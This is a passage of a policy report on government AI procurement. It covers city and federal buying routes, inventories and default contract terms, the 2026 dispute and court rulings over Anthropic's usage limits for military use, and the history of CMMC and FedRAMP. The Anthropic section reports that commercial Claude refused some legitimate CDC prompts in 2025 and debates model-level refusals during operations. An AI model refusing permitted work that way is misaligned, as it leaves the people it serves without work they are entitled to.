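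Finally, cities and suppliers had not settled who should check a system after launch. The supplier of one gunshot detection system provided no performance evaluations, so city staff devised their own measures. Seven of the 19 employees thought that suppliers should do this work. Others pointed out that suppliers may be unwilling to report poor results. Johnson and colleagues would give most of the work to government employees, who can better represent the needs of city staff and residents. This is sound advice for a city that has analysts, but a small town may need to share analysts with its neighbours.

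The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal competition. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not count purchases, so they cannot establish what share were made this way.

### Why officials avoid the slow route

Senior VA leaders told GAO that agencies are no longer buying innovation when a contract takes two years to award. Agencies also need experts to write the AI requirements for a new contract and judge the bids. An official without access to a data scientist can avoid much of this work by using an existing contract.

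Officials are also more likely to face blame for delay than for weak safety terms. People waiting for a system notice when it is late, but a missing test clause may go unnoticed until the system fails. If weak terms led to a serious failure in one purchase out of 50, an official who handled ten purchases before changing jobs would have an 82 percent chance of never seeing one, while an agency that made 500 purchases should expect ten such failures.

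The White House has also encouraged speed. An April 2025 fact sheet described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk. These officers also oversee the safeguards for high-impact AI and can waive them. There appears to be no study of how agencies reward speed or punish weak terms, so this explanation rests on reasoning and cases like FEMA's.

### When fast purchase serves the public

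Slow purchasing can harm people too. Suppose a new claims tool would shorten the wait for a benefit by ten days for 1,000 people a month. A six-month review would add 60,000 days of waiting across all claimants, compared with about 5,000 for a two-week review.

Now suppose the tool has a one in ten chance of a fault that wrongly refuses 1,000 people, who each wait 100 days for a correction, for an expected loss of 10,000 days. If either review would find the fault, only the two-week review is worth the delay. The six-month review would be worthwhile only if the chance of the fault were above 60 percent, or if a wrongful refusal did much more harm per day than an ordinary wait, which it may well do.

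The need for speed more often justifies shortening a review than skipping it. Fast procurement can also improve safety, because it lets an agency replace a faulty system quickly.

### Three remedies and their cost in time

| Route | Lower thresholds | Inventory | Default terms for all software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | Reviewed before purchase | Listed afterwards | Covered if the supplier accepts |
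| Free tools | Reviewed only if the threshold is zero | Listed if staff report them | No negotiated contract |
| Added AI features | No new purchase to review | Listed if staff notice them | Covered |
| Orders under existing contracts | Little effect | Listed | Covered once the main contract has the terms |
| Agreements outside the FAR | Little effect | Defense uses omitted | Covered if agency policy requires it |
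| National security systems | Little effect | Omitted | Depends on separate rules |

#### Lower thresholds

Lowering the price threshold for full review would catch more tools but take a lot of staff time. An agency that made 1,000 small software purchases a year and spent ten hours reviewing each would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time officials. Screening every purchase for 15 minutes and giving the 50 riskiest a ten-hour review would take 750 hours.

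An agency can set separate thresholds for competition and safety. For example, it could keep buying $15,000 of software without competing quotes while screening all AI tools, including free ones, for the data they handle and the decisions they affect.

#### Inventories

An inventory doesn't delay purchases, but it usually records a system after people have started using it. OMB requires agencies to list AI embedded in other software and AI that a third party bought for them. Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories by 22 December, so a tool adopted the next day could go unlisted for a year unless the agency updated its inventory sooner.

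OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including meeting transcription and first drafts of documents, unless a use is high-impact. This saves time, but a free transcription tool with poor privacy terms could go unnoticed in a single agency-wide entry. OMB asks agencies who supplied each system and, for deployed high-impact uses, whether they tested it. It also asks whether they bought the system, had it developed under contract or built it in-house, but not which purchasing route they used or whether the contract allows testing. Adding those two questions would take little time and would show how many systems agencies acquired by each route.

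Even a better form would depend on honest and consistent answers. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites independent audits that found substantial under-reporting and inconsistent categories in federal inventories.

#### Default terms

An agency could put a short set of AI terms into every software contract, whether or not the product contains AI. The supplier would have to notify the agency before adding AI, let the agency switch it off and test it, and report serious faults. Lawyers would draft the terms once, and the terms would protect buyers even if they did not recognise that a product contained AI. With these terms in the underlying contracts, GSA could have tested its unrequested chatbot, and FEMA would have had a basis for testing its planning tool.

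Most of the extra time goes into negotiating with suppliers that object. A large agency can often insist on its own terms, but a small city may have to accept the supplier's terms or lose software it needs. Default terms are still the best of the three remedies for added features and for orders under existing contracts, because they apply before anyone has spotted a problem. They do little for free tools, whose terms staff usually cannot negotiate. For those tools, the agency needs the quick screening and the power to block any that fail it.

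## When the seller and the government disagree over limits on use

Agencies usually struggle to obtain safeguards that a supplier has not offered. In early 2026, however, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) had a dispute with Anthropic because the company wanted its contract to forbid two uses of its Claude models. The department rejected both limits and then excluded Anthropic from its supply chain.

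### From negotiation to exclusion

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the undisputed facts. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, Anthropic received one of the department's four $200 million AI agreements.

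That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memorandum directing that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms.

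Under such a term, a supplier cannot use its contract to forbid something the law permits. Government lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and outsiders may never see their judgment if the work is classified. If the law changes, the permitted uses change too, without a new negotiation. GSA's March draft of its AI clause contained a similar licence, which the agency later narrowed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A developer has special knowledge of its model's reliability, but it has no comparable authority on what surveillance law should allow. The objection about reliability could also disappear as models improve.

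On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

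The formal determinations, under two separate statutes, are dated 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo justifying the designation. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "we are very close here". The department nevertheless ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The power to exclude a supplier

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out several ordinary options for an agency that dislikes a supplier's terms. The agency can end a contract for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants it, or for cause after a breach. It can decline to award new work to a company it finds is not a responsible supplier. In serious cases it can suspend or debar a company, which generally bars the company from federal contracts for a period, but the company gets notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic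 accepted that the department was free to stop buying Claude.

The two statutes Hegseth used let the department exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of software and technology services. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

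Section 4713 also normally gives the supplier 30 days to respond before being excluded. Hegseth bypassed this step under an exception for urgent national security interests. Anthropic replied that a genuine emergency was hard to reconcile with keeping Claude in military use for up to six months. The objection is reasonable, although replacing a model in a working system can take months even when the risk is real.

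Anthropic knew of no earlier public use of section 4713. Congress had in mind companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software firm with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker.

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because different courts review decisions under the two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the February directives on 26 March, then on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one.

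| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do, besides sabotage? | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department exclude Anthropic? | To punish public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
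| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Lin concluded that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts or hacking. She reasoned that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage, even if officials find it stubborn.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, interpreted different statutory language. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. Under their reading, the supplier's reason for doing so did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none.

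Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 also required malicious intent, because Congress wrote it to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. In her view, it did not cover a US company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

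The wording plausibly supports the majority's reading, since a person can manipulate something without malice. But this reading removes an important limit on the power. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so most could meet this part of the definition. Their protection would then depend on the requirements to show that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not work.

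#### Disagreements that the statutes do not explain

The courts also reached opposite conclusions about free speech. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and to the memo in which Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but saw the conflict as a contractual dispute and found that the speech had not caused the exclusion.

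Part of the difference may come from the scope of Lin's case, which included the ban across all agencies and the order to military contractors to cut every commercial tie. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. Even so, both courts were judging the motives of the same officials in the same week, and their conclusions are hard to reconcile.

The two courts also treated missed procedural steps differently. Defence regulations assign the section 3252 risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin found that the record showed no real consideration of milder measures, and she held that these errors could have affected the decision. In the other case, the majority treated procedural shortfalls under section 4713 as harmless, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition as reported in The Vanguard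 USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

#### The request for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November and that the court had not announced a decision by then.

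The department can meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies may use it. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it would need to do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### Who should decide military uses

The government argues that voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and neither should have to share control of the armed forces with a supplier. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal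 Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is a strong argument about who should make decisions. A company's directors do not answer to the public for a military failure. And if one company may forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons, another supplier could impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as a ban on using its model to help defend a particular ally.

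The government also argues that a tool that might refuse is unreliable. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. But according to Lin's ruling, Amodei had told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to that use.

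Much of the reliability argument depends on whether a limit exists only in the contract or also in the model. A contractual ban cannot make software stop working. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its military usage policy and could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery. A refusal learned in training, however, can stop a task even if the contract allows it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

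The record contains one clear example of refusals. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this. The incident shows that safeguards for the general public can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which the military was using.

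The department could also measure refusals. The department and its cloud suppliers already tested each new Claude model before approving it, and a delivered model did not change until they replaced it. A 299-case test like the one for benefits software could show whether Claude refused fewer than 1 percent of military requests. The test would not cover an emergency unlike any of its cases, and a 1 percent refusal rate might still be too high for a weapon. In that case the department would have good reason to choose another model.

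#### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic and its supporters argue that "lawful" is too weak a standard because the law has gaps. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported the company on surveillance in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and an accompanying brief. As an example of a gap, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without the warrant they would generally need to demand similar records from a phone company. Analysts could never follow millions of people by hand, but AI could make searches on that scale practical.

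The law also leaves much of the policy on autonomous weapons to the department. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban these weapons, and a secretary can revise it without a vote in Congress.

A second argument is that developers know where their models fail. This supports requiring them to disclose those failures and allowing them to refuse to sell. It is a weaker argument for giving them a veto over use, because the department knows more about the weapon, the target and the consequences of not acting. A contract could require the supplier to list the tasks for which it considers the model unsafe, and require the department to test the model on those tasks before using it for them.

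The third argument is that punishment will discourage safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, argued in an October brief that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to exclusion, MeriTalk reports. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions, and no study appears to show that developers have removed safeguards because of the case. But even a lawsuit that a company wins could deter it, if defending the suit means months of uncertainty for its customers.

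On balance, the department was entitled to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Its case for going further is much weaker, because Anthropic had offered to help move the work to another supplier. The department could have protected its control of military decisions by ending the contract, without signalling to other companies that a disagreement could get them treated as a security risk.

### What other suppliers accepted

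Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised the same concerns. The press reported in February that xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The parts it published allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but referred to existing law and defence policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. It later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Lin's ruling.

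The two companies' public aims were closer than their quarrel suggests. OpenAI accepted the department's general standard and relied on existing rules and technical controls, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even if the law permitted them. OpenAI's arrangement is easier for a government to accept, but it protects the public less if the rules it refers to are weak. Its technical controls could also interrupt an operation, which a contractual ban alone could not. Outsiders cannot judge how the arrangement works without seeing the full contract and knowing what the controls block.

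### Bargaining power in numbers

The $200 million agreements are small compared with the suppliers' revenue, though they look large compared with most software contracts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its annualised revenue was $14 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 above $20 billion, according to Sherwood News, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for that year.

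| Supplier | Yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | About 0.3% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Under 1% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Over $400 billion | Under 0.05% |

These shares overstate the value of the agreements, because the government does not have to spend the full $200 million and Anthropic's agreement covered two years. Spread evenly, the maximum comes to $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. The annualised figures for Anthropic and OpenAI project recent sales over a full year, so actual revenue may differ.

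A buyer of this size can obtain a safeguard that costs the supplier little. If yearly independent tests cost $3 million, they would take 3 percent of a $100 million contract. But if the buyer wanted a change to the general model that led other customers to spend 2 percent less, it would cost the supplier $280 million a year at Anthropic's February revenue rate, and a company interested only in money would give up the contract. A small firm with $40 million in sales and a $10 million government contract would find it much harder to refuse.

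Excluding Anthropic gave the department far more power over the company than buying from it did. Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with another model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

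The company made that estimate on the assumption that the restrictions took full effect. The government later accepted that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude in other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the other designation. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly after March, but this does not show that the threat was empty, because Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest restrictions.

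### Can purchasing make models safer in general?

Supporters of procurement as a policy tool hope that safeguards bought for the government will reach everyone else. This can happen when a supplier only has to do the work once. A developer that builds an audit trail or writes a better account of its model's failures for one agency can offer the same thing to a hospital or a bank at little extra cost.

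There is evidence of such spillovers outside AI. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities also became more likely to adopt the standard, and more local building professionals trained in it. AI testing could develop similarly, since government demand would give independent testers steady work and experience that could also benefit private buyers.

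A building certificate is public, however, and a builder cannot easily put up one version of a building for the city and another for everyone else, whereas an AI supplier can sell different versions to different customers. Claude Gov had fewer usage restrictions than the commercial product, and its monitoring could record risks but not intervene. A government that demands stricter safeguards could also receive a special version while the public model stays the same. Government purchasing is therefore most likely to improve models generally when the government asks for something that is useful to other customers and a separate version would be expensive to supply.

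A government's buying power can also make models less safe if the government wants fewer limits on their use. Under the "any lawful use" policy, the government asks suppliers to remove limits, and a company that trains one model for all its customers might weaken the safeguards for all of them to keep defence work.

Contracts are also a poor substitute for law on questions that affect the whole public. The parties negotiate in private, and a person under surveillance generally cannot sue the government for breaking its promise to a software company. Anthropic's agreement was due to last two years, while a statute stays in force until Congress changes it. Most importantly, Anthropic's limits covered only Claude, so even if the department had accepted them, it could have used another company's model for the same surveillance.

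A contractual limit can still give some protection until Congress acts, which is a good reason to let suppliers set limits and agencies accept them. But Congress should itself decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or to kill without a human decision, and its answer should bind every agency and supplier. Contracts are better suited to questions about a particular product, such as which tests it must pass, which requests it refuses and how the agency can replace it.

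## How long cybersecurity requirements took to reach contracts

The US government has used contracts to impose cybersecurity duties for more than a decade. The Department of Defense put its first such duty into suppliers' contracts in 2013. Thirteen years later, it still does not generally require outside checks of suppliers' compliance. The government's approval programme for cloud services had outside checks within about a year, but agencies also used many services that had never gone through them.

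### From a contract clause to an outside check

On 18 November 2013 the Department of Defense added clause 252.204-7012 to its purchasing rules. Contractors that held unclassified technical information had to protect it on their own networks and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In 2015 the department changed the clause to require a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, and contractors had until 31 December 2017 to meet it. The version of the standard now in force has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in.

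For the next eight years the government mostly took contractors' word that they complied, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. In 2022 the department's inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors it reviewed. Ten firms are too few to estimate an industry-wide failure rate, but the result suggests that self-reporting was unreliable.

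The department announced a remedy in 2019, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, many companies would need a certificate from an independent assessor before they could win a contract. (Some accounts date the programme to 2020, when the department published the first version.)

| Date | Step | Check on the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2013 | First safeguarding clause | None as a routine |
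| 31 December 2017 | Deadline to meet SP 800-171 | Contractor's own word |
| 2019 | Department announces CMMC | Same |
| 30 November 2020 | Interim rule takes effect | Contractor files a score; government assesses some firms |
| 4 November 2021 | Department announces a redesign, CMMC 2.0 | Same |
| 16 December 2024 | Programme rule of 15 October takes effect | Outside certificates become available |
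| 10 November 2025 | Purchasing rule of 10 September takes effect; Phase 1 begins | Self-assessment becomes a condition of award |
| 10 November 2026 | Planned start of Phase 2, now suspended | Outside certificate for many contracts |
| November 2027 | Planned start of Phase 3, now suspended | Government assessment for the most sensitive work |
| November 2028 | Planned full use, now suspended | All applicable contracts |

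The first outside certificates came 11 years after the first clause. Phase 2 would have begun eight days short of 13 years after that clause, and about seven years after CMMC was announced. Full use would have taken 15 years from the first clause.

The redesign accounts for part of the delay. Under the 2020 interim rule, the department planned to apply CMMC to nearly all its contracts from October 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* notes that CMMC 2.0 cut the levels from five to three and let more companies assess themselves. These changes made the programme cheaper but required new rules, and the planned date for full use moved back three years.

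### The suspension of Phase 2

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. The office of the department's chief information officer says the programme is "paused in Phase 1", so officials may require only self-assessments. Contractors must still protect information, and the government still assesses some of them itself.

Officials also had to undo requirements they had already imposed. Contracting officers were to amend open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and modify existing contracts that called for outside assessments, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that sells compliance software, says the changes to existing contracts were due at the next option or administrative modification. Agencies also use those occasions to add safety requirements.

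CMMC had been through two formal rulemakings, yet a memorandum halted its next phase in a day.

A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had since outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force at a congressional hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Phase 2 appears to have no new date.

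#### Was cost a good reason?

The department relied on Small Business Administration figures, which Secureframe reports as about $593,800 for a company that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. If the two figures cover the same work apart from the assessment, dropping the outside assessor saves about $205,000, or 35 percent, and the other 65 percent is the cost of duties the department has not lifted.

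Costs also vary a lot between firms. The head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told the November hearing that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs. That is far below the official average but still almost $40,000 per employee. A small firm may be unable to recover that cost from one contract.

The shortage of assessors was equally serious. By March 2026 there were 103 authorised assessment bodies, which had issued 1,074 certificates at the level Phase 2 would require, according to Secureframe. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need one, so 1.4 percent of them had one. A certificate lasts three years, so each body would have to complete about 250 assessments a year to keep them all certified, or roughly one every working day.

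*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, supported the pause and argued that the shortage was pushing up the price. But a pause may make the shortage worse, because few people will train as assessors if the department keeps postponing the work.

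Hiring assessors quickly risks inadequate vetting. An audit described in Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* found that two assessment bodies had obtained authorisation without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct. Four had obtained it without anyone confirming that their quality control leads held the right certificates.

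The department received more than 1,100 responses about reform, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Their support is weak evidence that the pause is good policy, since most people who respond to such requests have a contract to win or lose. The Cyber AB, which also has an interest because it accredits the assessors, defended outside verification but supported lowering costs.

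The department had a capacity problem, but it could have kept outside assessments for the companies that hold the most sensitive information. A blanket pause leaves those companies to assess their own security, the practice CMMC was meant to replace.

### Weapons programmes that left security out

CMMC covers contractors' own computer networks. Cybersecurity requirements for the weapons they build belong in each programme's contract, but GAO found that programme offices often left them out.

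*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) reported that Department of Defense testers had routinely found serious weaknesses between 2012 and 2017 in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development. In one test, two people gained access to a system in an hour and full control in a day. Another programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment.

GAO's 2021 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* examined how programmes turned security needs into contract terms. The contracts for three of the five programmes it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded. Five programmes cannot represent the whole Department of Defense, but the finding shows that a department can have a detailed security policy and still sign a major contract that includes none of it. The Air Force was the only military service that had issued service-wide guidance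 on writing such requirements into contracts.

GAO also found contracts that did not state the criteria for accepting the work or how the government would verify it. These omissions make requirements expensive to enforce later. Suppose a contract requires a "secure" radio, and testers easily take control of the finished product. The contractor can reply that it followed the agreed design and that the contract never mentioned such a test. The programme must then argue about the meaning of "secure" or pay for a redesign, at a price negotiated with the only company able to do the work. If the contract had required the radio to withstand a specified attack before acceptance, the contractor would have had to pay for the repair.

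### Cloud services and FedRAMP

In a memorandum of 8 December 2011, OMB told agencies to use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for cloud services. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to check its service, and other agencies can reuse the results instead of repeating the assessment. The programme issued its first authorisation about a year later, in December 2012.

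FedRAMP introduced outside assessment faster than CMMC partly because it covers a limited number of services that many agencies share, while CMMC has to cover tens of thousands of separate companies. FedRAMP also used outside assessors from the start, so no supplier had grown used to certifying itself.

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reported that 15 of 24 large agencies did not always use FedRAMP, although the rule required it. One agency was using 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 were using a total of 157. Eight years after OMB's memorandum, a system of outside checks was working, but agencies could bypass it and still use the services they wanted.

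Use of FedRAMP was nevertheless growing well before Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. Authorisations at the 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. The law, which was set to last five years, told agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment was adequate. This addressed the duplicated work that had undermined the programme, since an agency that distrusts another's approval can demand the same evidence again.

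In March 2025 GSA, which runs FedRAMP, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. The old process relied on long written descriptions of a company's security and usually required an agency to sponsor the application. The new one aims to use automated evidence that companies can update continuously, and it removes the need for a sponsor.

That August, FedRAMP prioritized AI chatbots for everyday use by federal staff. To qualify, services needed features such as business-grade access controls and guarantees to keep agencies' data separate. These requirements protect data but, like other security checks, do not test the quality of a chatbot's answers.

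### What made companies comply

The risk of losing work appears to be the strongest incentive to comply, even when a private buyer imposes the condition. Secureframe reports that in April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers handling sensitive data on defence programmes to prove their certification by 30 July where the government contract required it. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip a risk survey if they report an assessment at the middle CMMC level, which can be a self-assessment.

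Such pressure may help explain why 78 percent of respondents to a Redspin survey were continuing towards certification or already had it, as MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports. Redspin sells assessments, and companies committed to certification were probably more likely to answer.

Lawsuits give contractors another incentive to comply. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important contract term may owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. On 3 November 2026, two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over alleged cybersecurity failures. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) says this was the largest settlement under the Justice Department's 2021 initiative on cyber fraud and followed a whistleblower's lawsuit. Legal 500's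 *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) adds that the government did not have to identify a data breach.

The law makes a false self-assessment risky, but it works slowly. The allegations against the two companies began with claims from January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. The law also depends heavily on insiders willing to report their employer. A careful small firm might avoid defence work because of the same risk, especially if it cannot tell which of its files the rules cover.

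One of the main complaints about CMMC is that it is unclear which information it covers. Government offices and large contractors often label information as sensitive when it is not, or fail to say which parts are, so suppliers pay to protect everything. According to SmartCert's chief executive, the department's task force concluded that clearer labels could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

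### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI requirements have reached contracts faster than outside verification reached defence contractors. GSA's clause for language models took effect 25 months after OMB issued its first memorandum on buying AI in September 2024. However, the defence department also had a clause early on, and it spent most of the 13 years before outside verification trying to establish whether contractors complied. GSA's clause has the advantage of giving the government a right to test from the outset, but if no agency uses that right, the government would be relying on suppliers' word.

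#### Reusing the machinery

Much of the existing system for cybersecurity requirements can also be used for AI. GSA's clause has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as the defence clause of 2013, and both require suppliers to preserve evidence for 90 days. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defence Department to develop AI security standards as an extension of existing frameworks, including CMMC. In October 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael asked an advisory board to study whether a common security authorisation could cover commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

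Reusing an older programme saves time, but any delay in that programme would also delay the AI duties. If Congress and the department attach AI checks to CMMC's outside assessments, the checks cannot begin until the department decides how those assessments will work. Security assessors would also need new skills to judge a model's answers.

#### Faster change and less settled tests

If an AI certificate lasted three years, as CMMC's does, and a supplier replaced its model every six months, the certificate would cover six models, of which only the first had been tested. Even for ordinary networks, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants less emphasis on assessments at a single point in time, SC Media reports. AI needs repeated testing even more, so the automated approach of FedRAMP 20x is a better template than a three-year certificate.

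Updates to standards also reach contracts slowly. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the defence department still holds contractors to the second. A two-year lag is tolerable for a password rule, since the old rule still gives some protection, but it could make a list of tests for AI agents useless if the agents had gained abilities the tests didn't cover.

Cybersecurity assessors can check a company's network against 110 agreed requirements, but no comparable list suits every AI system. This is a reason to put stable duties, such as giving notice of changes and allowing tests, into regulations, and to specify the tests in documents that agencies can revise quickly.

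#### Fewer systems to check

The number of AI systems needing close scrutiny is still small, which is one clear advantage over defence cybersecurity. Agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025, whereas 76,600 companies might need an outside CMMC certificate. If experienced caseworkers spent 50 hours preparing answers for a 299-case test of each use, that would take about 22,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 13 people. Some uses would need much larger tests and scarcer experts, but a shortage of assessors is still a weaker excuse for delaying AI requirements than it was for delaying CMMC.

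However, the small number partly reflects how agencies apply the label. An agency that classifies its own AI as high-impact takes on the work itself, which gives it a reason to leave the label off. Offices that mark information as sensitive have little reason to hold back, because they pass most of the cost to contractors. Defence cybersecurity therefore tends to cover too much, while AI oversight is more likely to cover too little. Clearer definitions would help with both, but someone outside the agency also needs to check the AI uses it has decided not to label.

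## Staged theories of organisational change and how well they fit

Management scholars have long described organisational change as a series of ordered stages. If one of these models is right, officials could use it to tell how far an agency has got with an AI safety requirement and what it needs to do next. However, most of the models come from psychology or from experience in companies, and researchers have rarely tested whether the stages really follow one another. Agencies can also move backwards, as the US defence department did when it took its cybersecurity requirements from a contract clause almost to compulsory outside certification, then fell back on self-assessment.

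### Four models

#### Lewin's three steps

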